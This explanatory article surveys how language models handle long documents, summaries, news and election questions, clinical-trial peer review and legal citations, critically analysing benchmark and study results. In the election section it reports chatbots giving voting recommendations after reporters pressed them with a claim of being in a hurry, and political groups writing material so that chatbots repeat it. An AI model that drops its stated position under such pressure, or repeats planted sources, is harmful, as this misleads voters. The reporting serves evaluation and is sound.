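- Dev earns twice as much as Carla.

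To find Dev's wage, the model has to go from $320 to $640, back to $320 and up to $640 again. Without any one of the four statements, it can't work out the answer. Moon and Lim presented the statements in this order, in reverse or shuffled. For comparison, they also wrote lists in which every statement gave one person's wage outright, and asked about one of the people. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 200 questions of each kind:

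| Statements | Approximate length in tokens | One wage from a list | Chain in order | Chain shuffled | Chain reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 99.5% | 98% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 200 | 99.5% | 94% | 86% | 65% |
| 50 | 500 | 99.5% | 80.5% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 99.5% | 47.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

The model nearly always failed on a reversed chain of 200 statements, which fills about three pages. A tester who looked only at the third column, where the scores are almost perfect at every length, would miss this failure. GPT-4o, a stronger model, found single wages every time but solved only 78.5% of reversed chains of 20 statements.

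Some of this failure is due to calculation rather than reading. A chain of 200 statements requires 199 steps, and errors compound as they did in the Tower of Hanoi, so an error rate of 0.4% per step would be enough to lower the score for the ordered chain to 47.5%. But the reversed chain needs the same arithmetic, and the model's score on it at 50 statements implies an error rate of about 4% per step, so the order in which a text presents its facts clearly matters too.

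Moon and Lim sorted the mistakes by type. With 50 statements, most were calculation errors. In longer chains, the models increasingly left people out. These people tended to come from the middle of the chain of reasoning, regardless of where their statements appeared on the page. Letting a model write and run code raised the score for adding up a list of 20 wages from 5% to 73%, but made little difference on an ordered chain of 50 statements.

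*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real documents in English and Chinese, including news, laws, medical texts and computer code. Its 1,500 questions cover texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, the longest of which would make a very thick novel. Some questions depend on one passage, such as identifying which item breaks a given rule. Others depend on the whole document, such as putting all its events in order or finding every contradiction.

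The best of the 46 models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with 73.4 points out of 100, GPT-5 with 72.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 69.9. In the main comparison, every model scored about 7 to 11 points lower on whole-document questions. Having to use more of the text explains only part of that gap, because finding contradictions is harder than finding a fact even on a single page. Models averaged over 80 on locating passages and ordering events, but under 49 on checking consistency and on keeping track of long conversations.

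Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored only slightly lower on the longest texts (71.8) than on the shortest (74.5), but most models declined more. Context window size was a poor guide to performance. MiniMax-Text-01, for example, accepts up to four million tokens but scored 45. Written reasoning helped models trained to produce it, raising Claude Sonnet 4's score from 56 to 70. Llama 3.1 405B, which had no such training, gained less than a point when prompted to think step by step.

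Chen and colleagues had leading models draft the questions and answers, then had people check them. They audited 300 and found 97.3% of the answers fully correct, which is good for documents of this length. Gemini's score of only 50.8 on the "extreme" questions needs more careful interpretation, because the researchers defined a question as extreme if at most one of five leading models, including Gemini, could answer it.

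Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, tested models without human checking by generating documents from known answers. Software filled a database with invented landlords, tenants and rents, then wrote leases from it. Roig could therefore ask for the total rent from all of one landlord's leases, or for details that no lease contained, and already know the correct reply. The best of more than 30 models got over 80% right when given 32,000 tokens of documents, but did worse with more. Questions that required combining several leases were much harder than questions about one.

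Roig also found that models that were good at finding facts were not necessarily good at reporting that a fact was missing. Under some conditions, several models invented answers to more than 70% of questions about missing facts. A tenant who asks a model about the break clause in a lease may not know whether the lease has one, and the needle test doesn't measure what the model will do if the clause is missing.

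### The models of late 2026

Newer models have largely overcome the problem of distractors, at least in one demanding test. In MRCR, the model receives a very long conversation in which the user has made several similar requests, such as eight requests for a poem about rain, and must reproduce the reply to one of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Each answer is still in one place, so MRCR is a much harder needle test but doesn't test whether a model can combine information.

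GraphWalks comes closer to that. The model receives a long list of links between points with meaningless names and must follow the links outwards from one point, step by step. Scores are out of 100, and models lose marks for both missing and wrong points. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on inputs of a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. In an easier version, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. As Chroma notes, a longer input in this test also means a larger network to explore, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

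Law firms and similar businesses need more than either test measures. The software company Harvey AI has published over 1,200 legal tasks, each with emails, spreadsheets and other files and a brief request like those a partner sends to a junior lawyer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model met 90.8% of the experts' marking criteria but met all of them on only 19.1% of tasks.

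Those two figures are compatible because the tasks have many criteria, with a median of 56. If a model missed each one independently with a probability of 9.2%, it would meet all 56 only about once in 200 tasks:

0.908^56 ≈ 0.005

If the misses fell at random, the model would succeed 11% of the time even with 23 criteria, the smallest number in any task. It actually succeeded 19.1% of the time, so the misses must have clustered, with many in some tasks and none in others. This would help a supervising lawyer who could tell which tasks had gone badly. Another Claude model did the marking, which adds some uncertainty, and the tasks test drafting as well as reading.

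An agent can also work without holding everything in its context window at once. InfoQ (2026) describes an experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows. This makes very long jobs possible, but the agent has to search for the right information. It may miss a conflict between an early requirement and a later one if nothing prompts it to search for the early one.

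### Charts, tables and scanned pages

Many documents present their most important information outside the running text, such as in charts. Surge AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI, wrote 100 questions about specialised charts, including survival curves in medical papers and diagrams that show how often the wind blows from each direction. An answer counts as correct if it falls within the range that experts consider acceptable for that chart. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% by looking at the image alone and 86.2% when it could also crop the image and run code on it. The same model can therefore read charts poorly or fairly well depending on its tools, and users often can't see which tools a product gives its model.

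Another Surge AI test used 100 professional PDFs with features such as dosage tables that run over several pages. Fable 5.1 met about 85% of the marking criteria, with or without tools.

With old documents, a model may also have to read the text from images of the pages. Databricks, a data company, tests whether models can find the right tables in historical US Treasury bulletins and calculate with them. Fable 5.1 scored 69.0% on the harder questions when given text already extracted from the pages. Databricks reports 57.9% for the earlier Fable 5 when it had to read images of the pages. The models and the software both differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reading images alone. But Anthropic says that all models score substantially lower when they have to work from the original PDFs. Anyone who uploads a scanned ledger should compare a few figures with the page before trusting a total.

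### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can go wrong even if the model found every relevant passage. Suppose a paper reports that, in a six-week trial at two clinics, adults over sixty who took a drug slept 20 minutes longer on average than those who took a placebo. A model might summarise this as "the drug improves sleep". The change from past to present tense makes a result about certain people seem to apply to everyone. The summary also omits the age group, the length of the trial and the modest size of the effect. If it also says that people with insomnia should take the drug, it turns a finding into advice.

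Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for changes of this kind in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most of the models made broader claims than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. Compared directly with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. That is less than five times the probability; if 20% of the human summaries had contained one, for example, the models' figure would have been about 55%.

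Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in that study, so we can't assume that general progress has removed the problem. But the models it tested are now well out of date, and we would have to repeat the comparison to know how current ones behave.

Some generalisations are acceptable. A textbook can state that aspirin relieves headaches without listing the trials, and a reader who asks for a one-sentence summary accepts that it will leave out some detail. What a summary can safely omit depends on its use. A journalist deciding whether to read the sleep paper loses little if the summary leaves out the age group, but the same omission could mislead a doctor treating a thirty-year-old. The prompt often doesn't indicate which kind of reader is asking.

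Automatic scoring is bad at catching this. Half of LongBench Pro's score for summaries comes from an estimate of how similar they are in meaning to a reference summary, and half from ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that the two share in the same order, allowing gaps. If P is that series' share of the words in the model's summary and R is its share of the words in the reference, a common version of the score is

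F = 2PR / (P + R)

Take as the reference "the drug improved sleep in adults over sixty", which has eight words. A summary that reads "the drug improved sleep in adults" shares all six of its words, so P = 1, R = 0.75 and F = 0.86. A faithful paraphrase, "people past sixty slept better on the drug", shares only "the drug" in the right order and scores 0.25. The similarity measure would probably be kinder to the paraphrase, but it might also barely notice two missing words. A person who knows that the trial was confined to older adults would see the problem at once. (Judging whether the trial itself supports its conclusion is a further task, which belongs to the critical appraisal of research.)

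A summary can also miss the point even when every sentence in it is accurate. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter describes asking Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. Claude gave useful information but summed the measure up as a way to give candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was about the influence of big money in politics. Supporters and opponents might well disagree about what the measure is about, so no answer key could settle the question, but a voter who read only the summary would not have known about the disagreement.

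### Answers about the news

When someone asks a chatbot about the news, the software usually has to find the documents before the model can read them, so more can go wrong. Suppose a user asks when the town library closes on Saturday. If the search returns last year's timetable and the model reports it faithfully, the error is in the search. If the search finds the right page but the model reads the row for Sunday, the error is in the reading. If the model gives the correct time but links to a page about the swimming pool, the error is in the attribution. The user can't tell these errors apart without opening the link, and better reading would fix only the second.

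The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published one of the largest studies of such answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which built on earlier work by the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They checked accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether the answers kept opinion separate from fact.

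The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, serious in 31% of answers, while 20% had major inaccuracies. Because these figures add up to 51%, at least 6% of answers must have had both. Major inaccuracies included both invented and outdated information, which have different causes. Answers are often outdated because a search returned an old page or the model relied on its training data without searching, but a source's age doesn't explain an invented quotation.

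Broadcasters have an interest in the result, because chatbots compete with them for readers and use their reporting. They are also well placed to notice when an answer misstates that reporting. A bigger limitation is that the study gives no comparable figure for people to set against the 45%. Busy readers also misremember articles and forget where they read them, and newspapers misquote one another. The study shows that the four products needed checking in 2025, but not that readers would have been better informed by spending the same time another way.

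### Propaganda and voting deadlines

A later test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), did include a comparison. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All the chatbots pointed out that this question rested on a false claim.

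The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of their answers. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the counts of outright failures:

| | Responses | Failed to challenge the false story |
|---|---|---|
| Six chatbots | 180 answers | 12 (7%) |
| Four search engines | 120 first pages of results | 18 (15%) |

NPR counted a search page as a failure only if all its relevant links gave false information. A page with one accurate article among several false ones therefore passed, even though a reader might have clicked on a false one. The chatbots still did better, although this rule favoured search. The test had only 30 questions, though, and a single obscure story could cause several tools to fail at once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

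The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which it produced a summary. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The questions were unusual, since each rested on a false story that a foreign state had spread.

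Chatbots handled sources carefully in some answers but not in others. ChatGPT's answer about how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president included the caveat that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not an audited count. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating the magazine. The error was serious because the name of a respected magazine would persuade readers to believe the story.

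The chatbots also relied on fact-checking that people had already done. In separate research that Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that none had. Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington told NPR that some conspiracy theories had been debunked only in Turkish, and that a chatbot could find and translate the articles. This gives chatbots an advantage over an English-language search, but only when someone has already written the article.

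Chatbots have improved at this since June 2024, when NewsGuard found that ten of them repeated Russian disinformation in about a third of their answers. Some of the prompts in that audit deliberately asked for disinformation (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*), so we can't measure the improvement by comparing the two results.

Chatbots did less well on questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy. Researchers put voters' questions about the November midterm elections to seven products: Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's two AI search features. In October, 13.9% of answers about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could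 have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

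Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its interface for programmers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared both ways of accessing Claude in an internal study and found similar results. If so, the choice of interface doesn't explain the errors, though publishing the comparison would strengthen the nonprofit's case.

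One plausible reason chatbots handled foreign propaganda better than a registration deadline is that the web contains many other deadlines in nearly identical words, for other states, for earlier elections, and for registering by post, online or in person. A false story about a monastery resembles few others, and several articles may explicitly debunk it. The two studies used different questions and standards, however, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

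Answers about voting were probably even worse two years earlier. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes a workshop at which election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of five models' answers as inaccurate. The methods differed, but a fall from over half to 14% is large enough that some of the improvement is probably real.

NPR reports that some political groups now write campaign material so that chatbots will find and repeat it. When a question contained an attack on a candidate, the chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy sites. When voters asked who was winning, all the chatbots commonly cited betting markets, which record what gamblers expect rather than how people say they will vote. A model can read such a page correctly and still give a poor answer because the page was a poor choice of source.

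A summary of candidates' positions can also turn into a recommendation. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, all but Gemini named candidates who matched the voter's stated views. The initial refusals made little difference, since the voter still got a list of names, with no explanation of how the model had weighed one policy against another.

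Caulfield suggests asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, which usually improves the answer. David Rand of Cornell University told Marketplace that people should put the same question to several models and examine any differences. This works best when the models make different mistakes. If they all use the same outdated page, they will give a voter the same wrong deadline, and the voter will need to check the election office's website to discover the error.

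## Finding errors in clinical trial papers

Before a medical journal publishes a clinical trial, its editor usually sends the paper to a few outside experts, called peer reviewers, who look for faults and advise whether to accept it. A summary of a sleep trial is accurate if it repeats what the paper reports about the drug, but a peer reviewer must judge whether the trial gives good reason to believe the result. That often requires knowledge that isn't in the paper.

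In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint called *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The team tested fifteen language models on trial papers in which researchers had planted errors. The Russian science magazine N + 1 reports that the models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, while human reviewers had found about 27%.

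### Fourteen planted errors

The human figure comes from an older experiment at the BMJ, a British medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training made reviewers better. They took three published papers about randomised trials, removed the authors' names, and put nine major and five minor errors into each.

Suppose a clinic tests whether text messages help people to remember their blood-pressure pills. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the messages, so any other differences between the two groups should be due to luck. The randomisation is biased if the receptionist instead signs up everyone who comes in the morning, because the group with messages may then contain more retired people, who may be better at taking their pills anyway. The clinic might also measure success with a home-made questionnaire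 that nobody has checked against the number of pills left in the bottle, or fail to mention whether an ethics committee approved the trial. N + 1 lists problems of all three kinds among those that the models can point out.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the BMJ's reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They noticed biased randomisation most often. On the second paper, reviewers who had studied at home found 3.14 major errors and those who had attended a one-day workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months after the training, the advantage was no longer clear.

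Rust's team gave the same papers to the models, none of which had special training in assessing medical research. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (AI checked medical studies. Are people no longer needed?) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finding 96% of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna 86%. Average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes across the models.

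The BMJ had put these papers on its website with descriptions of the errors, so the answers might have been in a model's training data. The team therefore made a second set by adding the same 14 types of error to reports of 58 trials published in 2026. Most of these trials appeared after the models' training had ended, and the models had no internet access, so they couldn't compare the altered papers with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of the errors in this set. A model that relied on memory should have done worse on new papers, so memory probably explains little of the result.

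Planted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones. If someone edits one sentence to say that a receptionist chose each patient's group, but the abstract still describes a computer-generated list, a model can detect the contradiction with little knowledge of trials. An author who misunderstands randomisation will tend to describe it wrongly throughout, so the paper may contain no such contradiction.

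### Reviewers who stopped looking

The 27% probably understates what the human reviewers could do. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to look for more. Geekweek quotes Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as telling Science that the comparison was slightly unfair because a language model does not stop looking.

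Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described in a letter to Times Higher Education how she had reviewed a paper without knowing it was part of another BMJ experiment. The journal had planted eight errors in the paper, and none of the 300 reviewers found more than five. Greenhalgh told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to write a fuller report, which the editors never requested. Her review would score 38% for finding three of the eight errors, although its advice to the editor was right.

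The reviewers in the larger experiment also gave better advice than you would expect from the number of errors they found. On the second paper, the untrained group found fewer than a quarter of the major errors, but 76% of them recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right recommendation for such poor papers.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, however. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation. They hadn't recognised a fatal flaw that would have made them stop. Some of the standards that today's models have learned were not yet common when the reviewers did their work. If the reviewers had aimed to list every error and had as much time as they needed, they would surely have scored above 27%, but it is hard to believe they would have reached 96%.

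### Models as markers

Two other language models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, marked the models' reviews blind against a fixed list of the planted errors. In the BMJ experiment, two people counted the errors identified in each review, and their counts agreed closely.

This difference matters because a marker has to judge whether a review has found an error. Suppose the answer key lists "patients allocated by time of visit" and the reviewer only asks for more detail about randomisation. A strict marker would give no credit, since that request would suit almost any paper, but a generous marker might accept it. If models mark more generously than people, part of the gap between 27% and 96% comes from the marking.

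There is some evidence that they are, at least when the task is looser. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a study in which Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University had Claude Opus write an equivalent for each of 134 human reviews of draft papers. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors, who read ten of the pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. The editors still clearly favoured the AI reviews, but the model's verdict alone would have made the preference look unanimous.

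Marking against a fixed answer key depends less on the marker's preferences than choosing between two reviews does, so the effect is probably smaller in Rust's study. It would still be worth having people mark a random sample of the reviews, particularly because both markers and the best performer were Claude models.

### What a flag is worth

Each of the BMJ's test papers contained all 14 errors, so a program that listed those 14 errors for every paper would have found 100% of them. It would have been useless to an editor, because it would have listed the same errors for a perfect paper. To judge whether a flagged error is real, an editor also needs to know how often the model flags an error where there is none.

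Rust's team did test this. Geekweek reports that when the papers had no planted errors, the models still flagged faults in 14–29% of cases. Let d be the share of real errors that a model detects, a the share of error-free cases in which it raises a false alarm, and p the share of cases that really contain the error. The chance that a flag is right is then

P(error | flag) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

Suppose a journal checks 1,000 papers for biased randomisation and 100 of them have it. A model that detects 96% of errors will flag 96 of those papers. With a false alarm rate of 29%, it will also flag 261 of the 900 sound ones. Only 27% of the 357 flagged papers will actually have biased randomisation. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with the detection rate kept at 96%.

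| Papers that really have the error | Flags that are right, 14% false alarms | Flags that are right, 29% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 77% |
| 10% | 43% | 27% |
| 2% | 12% | 6% |

Even at the same detection rate, a model can be right about most of its flags or hardly any, depending on how common the error is among the papers the journal receives. In the lower two rows of the table, an editor who rejected every flagged paper would be rejecting mostly sound ones.

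The absence of a flag is much more informative than a flag. In the example, the model passes 643 papers and only four of them have biased randomisation, or about one in 160. If human reviewers caught 27% of such errors and never raised a false alarm, 73 of the 973 papers they passed would have it, about one in 13. A model like this is therefore more reliable when it finds no sign of a particular error than when it flags one. An editor could use it to decide where a person should look harder, but not which papers to reject.

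The false alarm rate is uncertain because a paper without planted errors may have errors of its own. The models reported errors in unaltered papers from two leading medical journals, the Journal of the American Medical Association and the New England Journal of Medicine. The problem they reported most often was that the conclusions went further than the results, a mistake language models also tend to make when they summarise research. If some of the reported errors were real, the true false alarm rate is lower than 14–29%.

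In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published papers about AI and had experts examine 316 of the mistakes it reported. The experts confirmed 263, or 83%. That is far better than most of the results in the table, but the checker looked for mistakes that have a definite answer, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated figure. Competent reviewers would often disagree about whether an author has claimed too much.

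### Noticing what is missing

Less than a year before Rust's study, models had done badly at a similar task. CONSORT is a widely used checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested whether models could tell which items a paper had met. The models scored above 0.85 on items the papers had met, but rarely above 0.40 on items they had not. The researchers concluded that the models could help with preliminary screening but could not replace human appraisal.

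These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of real cases it catches. A model that scores 0.40 on unmet items might catch only a quarter of the omissions but raise no false alarms, or it might catch all of them but be wrong in three out of four flags. An editor could act on any flag from the first model, but the second would be useful only to someone with time to check every flag.

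The high score on items that were met is less impressive than it looks. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an analysis in which 463 abstracts from five leading journals met 67% of the requirements overall. If full papers did about as well, a program that answered "reported" to every question without reading anything would score 0.80 on the items that were met and zero on the others.

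The two studies' results differ partly because the researchers measured performance differently. Rust's headline figures count only the errors that a model found, while an F1 score also falls when the model raises false alarms. A model with 96% detection and 29% false alarms would have an F1 score of 0.76 if a third of the items were missing, but if a tenth were missing, its score would be only 0.42, hardly better than the CONSORT result.

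Newer models must account for some of the rest. Rust's fifteen models scored from 53% to 99% on the same kind of task, so the choice of model alone can nearly double the number of errors found. The best of them came out long after the CONSORT study.

But the tasks also differ. A model that finds biased randomisation can usually point to a sentence that describes it. To establish that a paper never explains how the researchers generated the random sequence, the model has to check the whole paper, and models have often been worse at reporting that a fact is missing than at finding one. The 14 planted errors include omissions, and the best models evidently caught nearly all of them, which suggests that this weakness has shrunk. Running Rust's models on the CONSORT papers, and counting false alarms in the same way, would show how much it has shrunk.

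### Good methods and false findings

A paper can describe excellent methods and still report made-up numbers. In experiments from June 2026 on how language models evaluate sources, scientific-sounding methods swayed the models, which overlooked implausible numbers. A model can have this weakness even if it scores highly at finding planted methodological errors, since a dishonest author can copy a sound description of randomisation from another trial.

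Some implausible numbers can be detected with arithmetic alone. If 20 patients each rate their pain with a whole number from 0 to 10, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05 and cannot be 3.48. An ordinary program can check every table in a paper for such errors, once somebody has identified which figures are averages of whole numbers. Other implausible results take medical knowledge to detect, such as a drug for mild headaches halving deaths from heart disease.

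Cicek and colleagues gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from research papers and asked whether the research had supported each one. ChatGPT saw only the hypothesis, not the paper's methods or results. In 2025 it was right about 80% of the time, and for 73% of the hypotheses it was right on all ten repeats. It correctly identified only 16% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported.

If all three figures describe the same answers, fewer than a quarter of the hypotheses were false, because a model that missed 84% of the false ones could not otherwise have reached 80% overall. Answering "supported" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%, at most four percentage points below the model's score. Published papers mostly report hypotheses that worked, and a model trained on many of them may have learned to favour that answer.

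If the model had a one-in-five chance of error each time it answered any question, it would have been right on all ten repeats for only about 11% of the hypotheses. It was right on all ten for 73%, so most of its errors must have recurred each time the same question was asked, and asking again would rarely have exposed them.

None of this conflicts with Rust's results. Guessing whether loyalty cards make customers spend more requires knowing how the world works, or what researchers tend to find, while finding biased randomisation requires careful reading of a paper the model has been given. A well-conducted trial can show that a drug does nothing, so a false hypothesis is not a sign of a methodological error. Anyone who wants to know whether a published claim is true should at least give the model the paper, though one paper may not be enough to settle the question.

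### Whether an error matters

When a model correctly flags an error, the editor still has to decide how serious it is. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles included in systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies. Journals had published corrections to 24 of them. Of the 38 errors corrected, six were major (they affected the conclusions), 20 were minor and 12 were trivial.

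One major error was a table of severe adverse events instead of serious ones. In medicine, "severe" describes how intense a symptom is, while an event is "serious" if, for example, it kills someone or puts them in hospital. A severe headache may not be serious, but even a mild heart attack is. Confusing the two terms could therefore make a drug look safer or more dangerous than it was.

How much an error matters also depends on who will use the paper. One paper with an error in the minor group mislabelled standard errors as standard deviations for a secondary outcome. The standard error is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another, divided by the square root of the number of patients. With 100 patients, the mistake makes the variation look ten times smaller than it was. The paper's own conclusion may still hold, but a researcher who combined the trial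 with others, weighting each by its precision as is usual, could give it a hundred times the weight it should have.

Errors that everyone agrees are serious can still need different responses. If the clinic's paper doesn't mention ethical approval, the researchers may have left out a line, or they may have experimented on patients without permission. The editor has to ask them, and may need to contact the hospital. The researchers could partly repair the home-made questionnaire by comparing it with pill counts from a new group of patients. They can't fix the lack of randomisation, because the receptionist has already sorted the patients by time of day. The editor could reject the paper, or publish it as a weaker kind of study with conclusions to match. If doctors are already relying on the paper, a correction or retraction becomes urgent.

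Rust now refuses to review papers without AI, and argues that leaving the assessment of medical research to people alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. Rust thinks human reviewers should concentrate on whether the work is new and how it fits into its field. N + 1's reporter is more cautious and likens the models to a spell-checker, since an error in an article need not mean that the research was unsound. The comparison understates the ability of programs that found errors most experts missed, but the reporter is right to leave the decision to people. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University and one of Bianchi's co-authors, similarly credits AI with spotting gaps and leaves judgement calls to people.

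King and Worthington suggest that some journals could do without routine human reviews. The author would submit the paper with an AI review and a reply to it, and the editor would judge from those. This could cut months from the process, and an author can often clear up a false alarm in a sentence. But the author also has the most to gain from explaining away a real error. To tell whether the reply clears up a false alarm or explains away an error, the editor would need to understand the trial about as well as the reviewers the AI replaced.

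## Court filings that cite invented cases

Lawyers in American courts normally cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, because judges are expected to follow precedent. Lawyers keep filing citations to decisions that no court made, even though a model's mistakes ought to be easier to catch here than in a review of a clinical trial, since anyone with access to court decisions can check the citations.

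The first prominent case was Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, Mata's lawyers had a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to help oppose the airline's request to dismiss the claim. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including one called Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they had persisted after others raised the problem. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

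### 2,184 decisions and no error rate

Charlotin, who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, had found 129 such cases by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. A year later the database listed 1,455. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that it listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 American cases. It had grown by about five entries a day since May, though some may be older decisions that readers had only just submitted.

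These figures don't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain such errors, because nobody knows how many do or how many filings people have written with AI. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the count omits errors that nobody noticed and any that a judge noticed but didn't write about. The total matters too, since 2,184 bad filings would be about 11% of 20,000 AI-assisted filings but only about 0.01% of 20 million. The count could be rising because more people use AI, because judges have started to look for its mistakes, or both.

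An experiment can measure how often models produce false citations, because the researchers know how many citations they checked. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested, which is now a year old.

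Even a low error rate is a problem in a document with many citations. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

### Invented, misquoted and misdescribed

A typical citation is Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). It gives the parties, the volume and first page of the decision in a series of law reports, the page that supports the point, the court and the year. A model can easily learn this format, but the numbers follow no pattern that would let the model predict them. If it hasn't memorised the case and doesn't abstain, it has to make the numbers up, and the result is an invented case.

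Looking up a reference usually takes about a minute, but failing to find it doesn't prove the case is invented. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that they could not look up in CourtListener, a free database. An AI checker using Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two-thirds of these as false, and one using GPT-5 flagged a quarter. Commercial databases are more complete but can charge up to $100 per query.

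In a false quotation, the case is real but the quoted words aren't in it. A model that has learned the gist of a decision can write a sentence that sounds like the judge, and text prediction doesn't mark whether a sentence is reproduced or newly composed. To check a quotation, someone has to search the decision for the words, which takes a few minutes if the full text is available.

The error that takes the most time to check is a real case that doesn't support the claim. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real decision that doesn't support this. Finding the error means reading the decision, which can take an hour or more if it is long and the point is subtle. The reader also needs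 to know whether a later court has overruled the decision and whether it applies in the court hearing the case. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), the central test of a citation's reliability is whether the authority supports the specific claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date.

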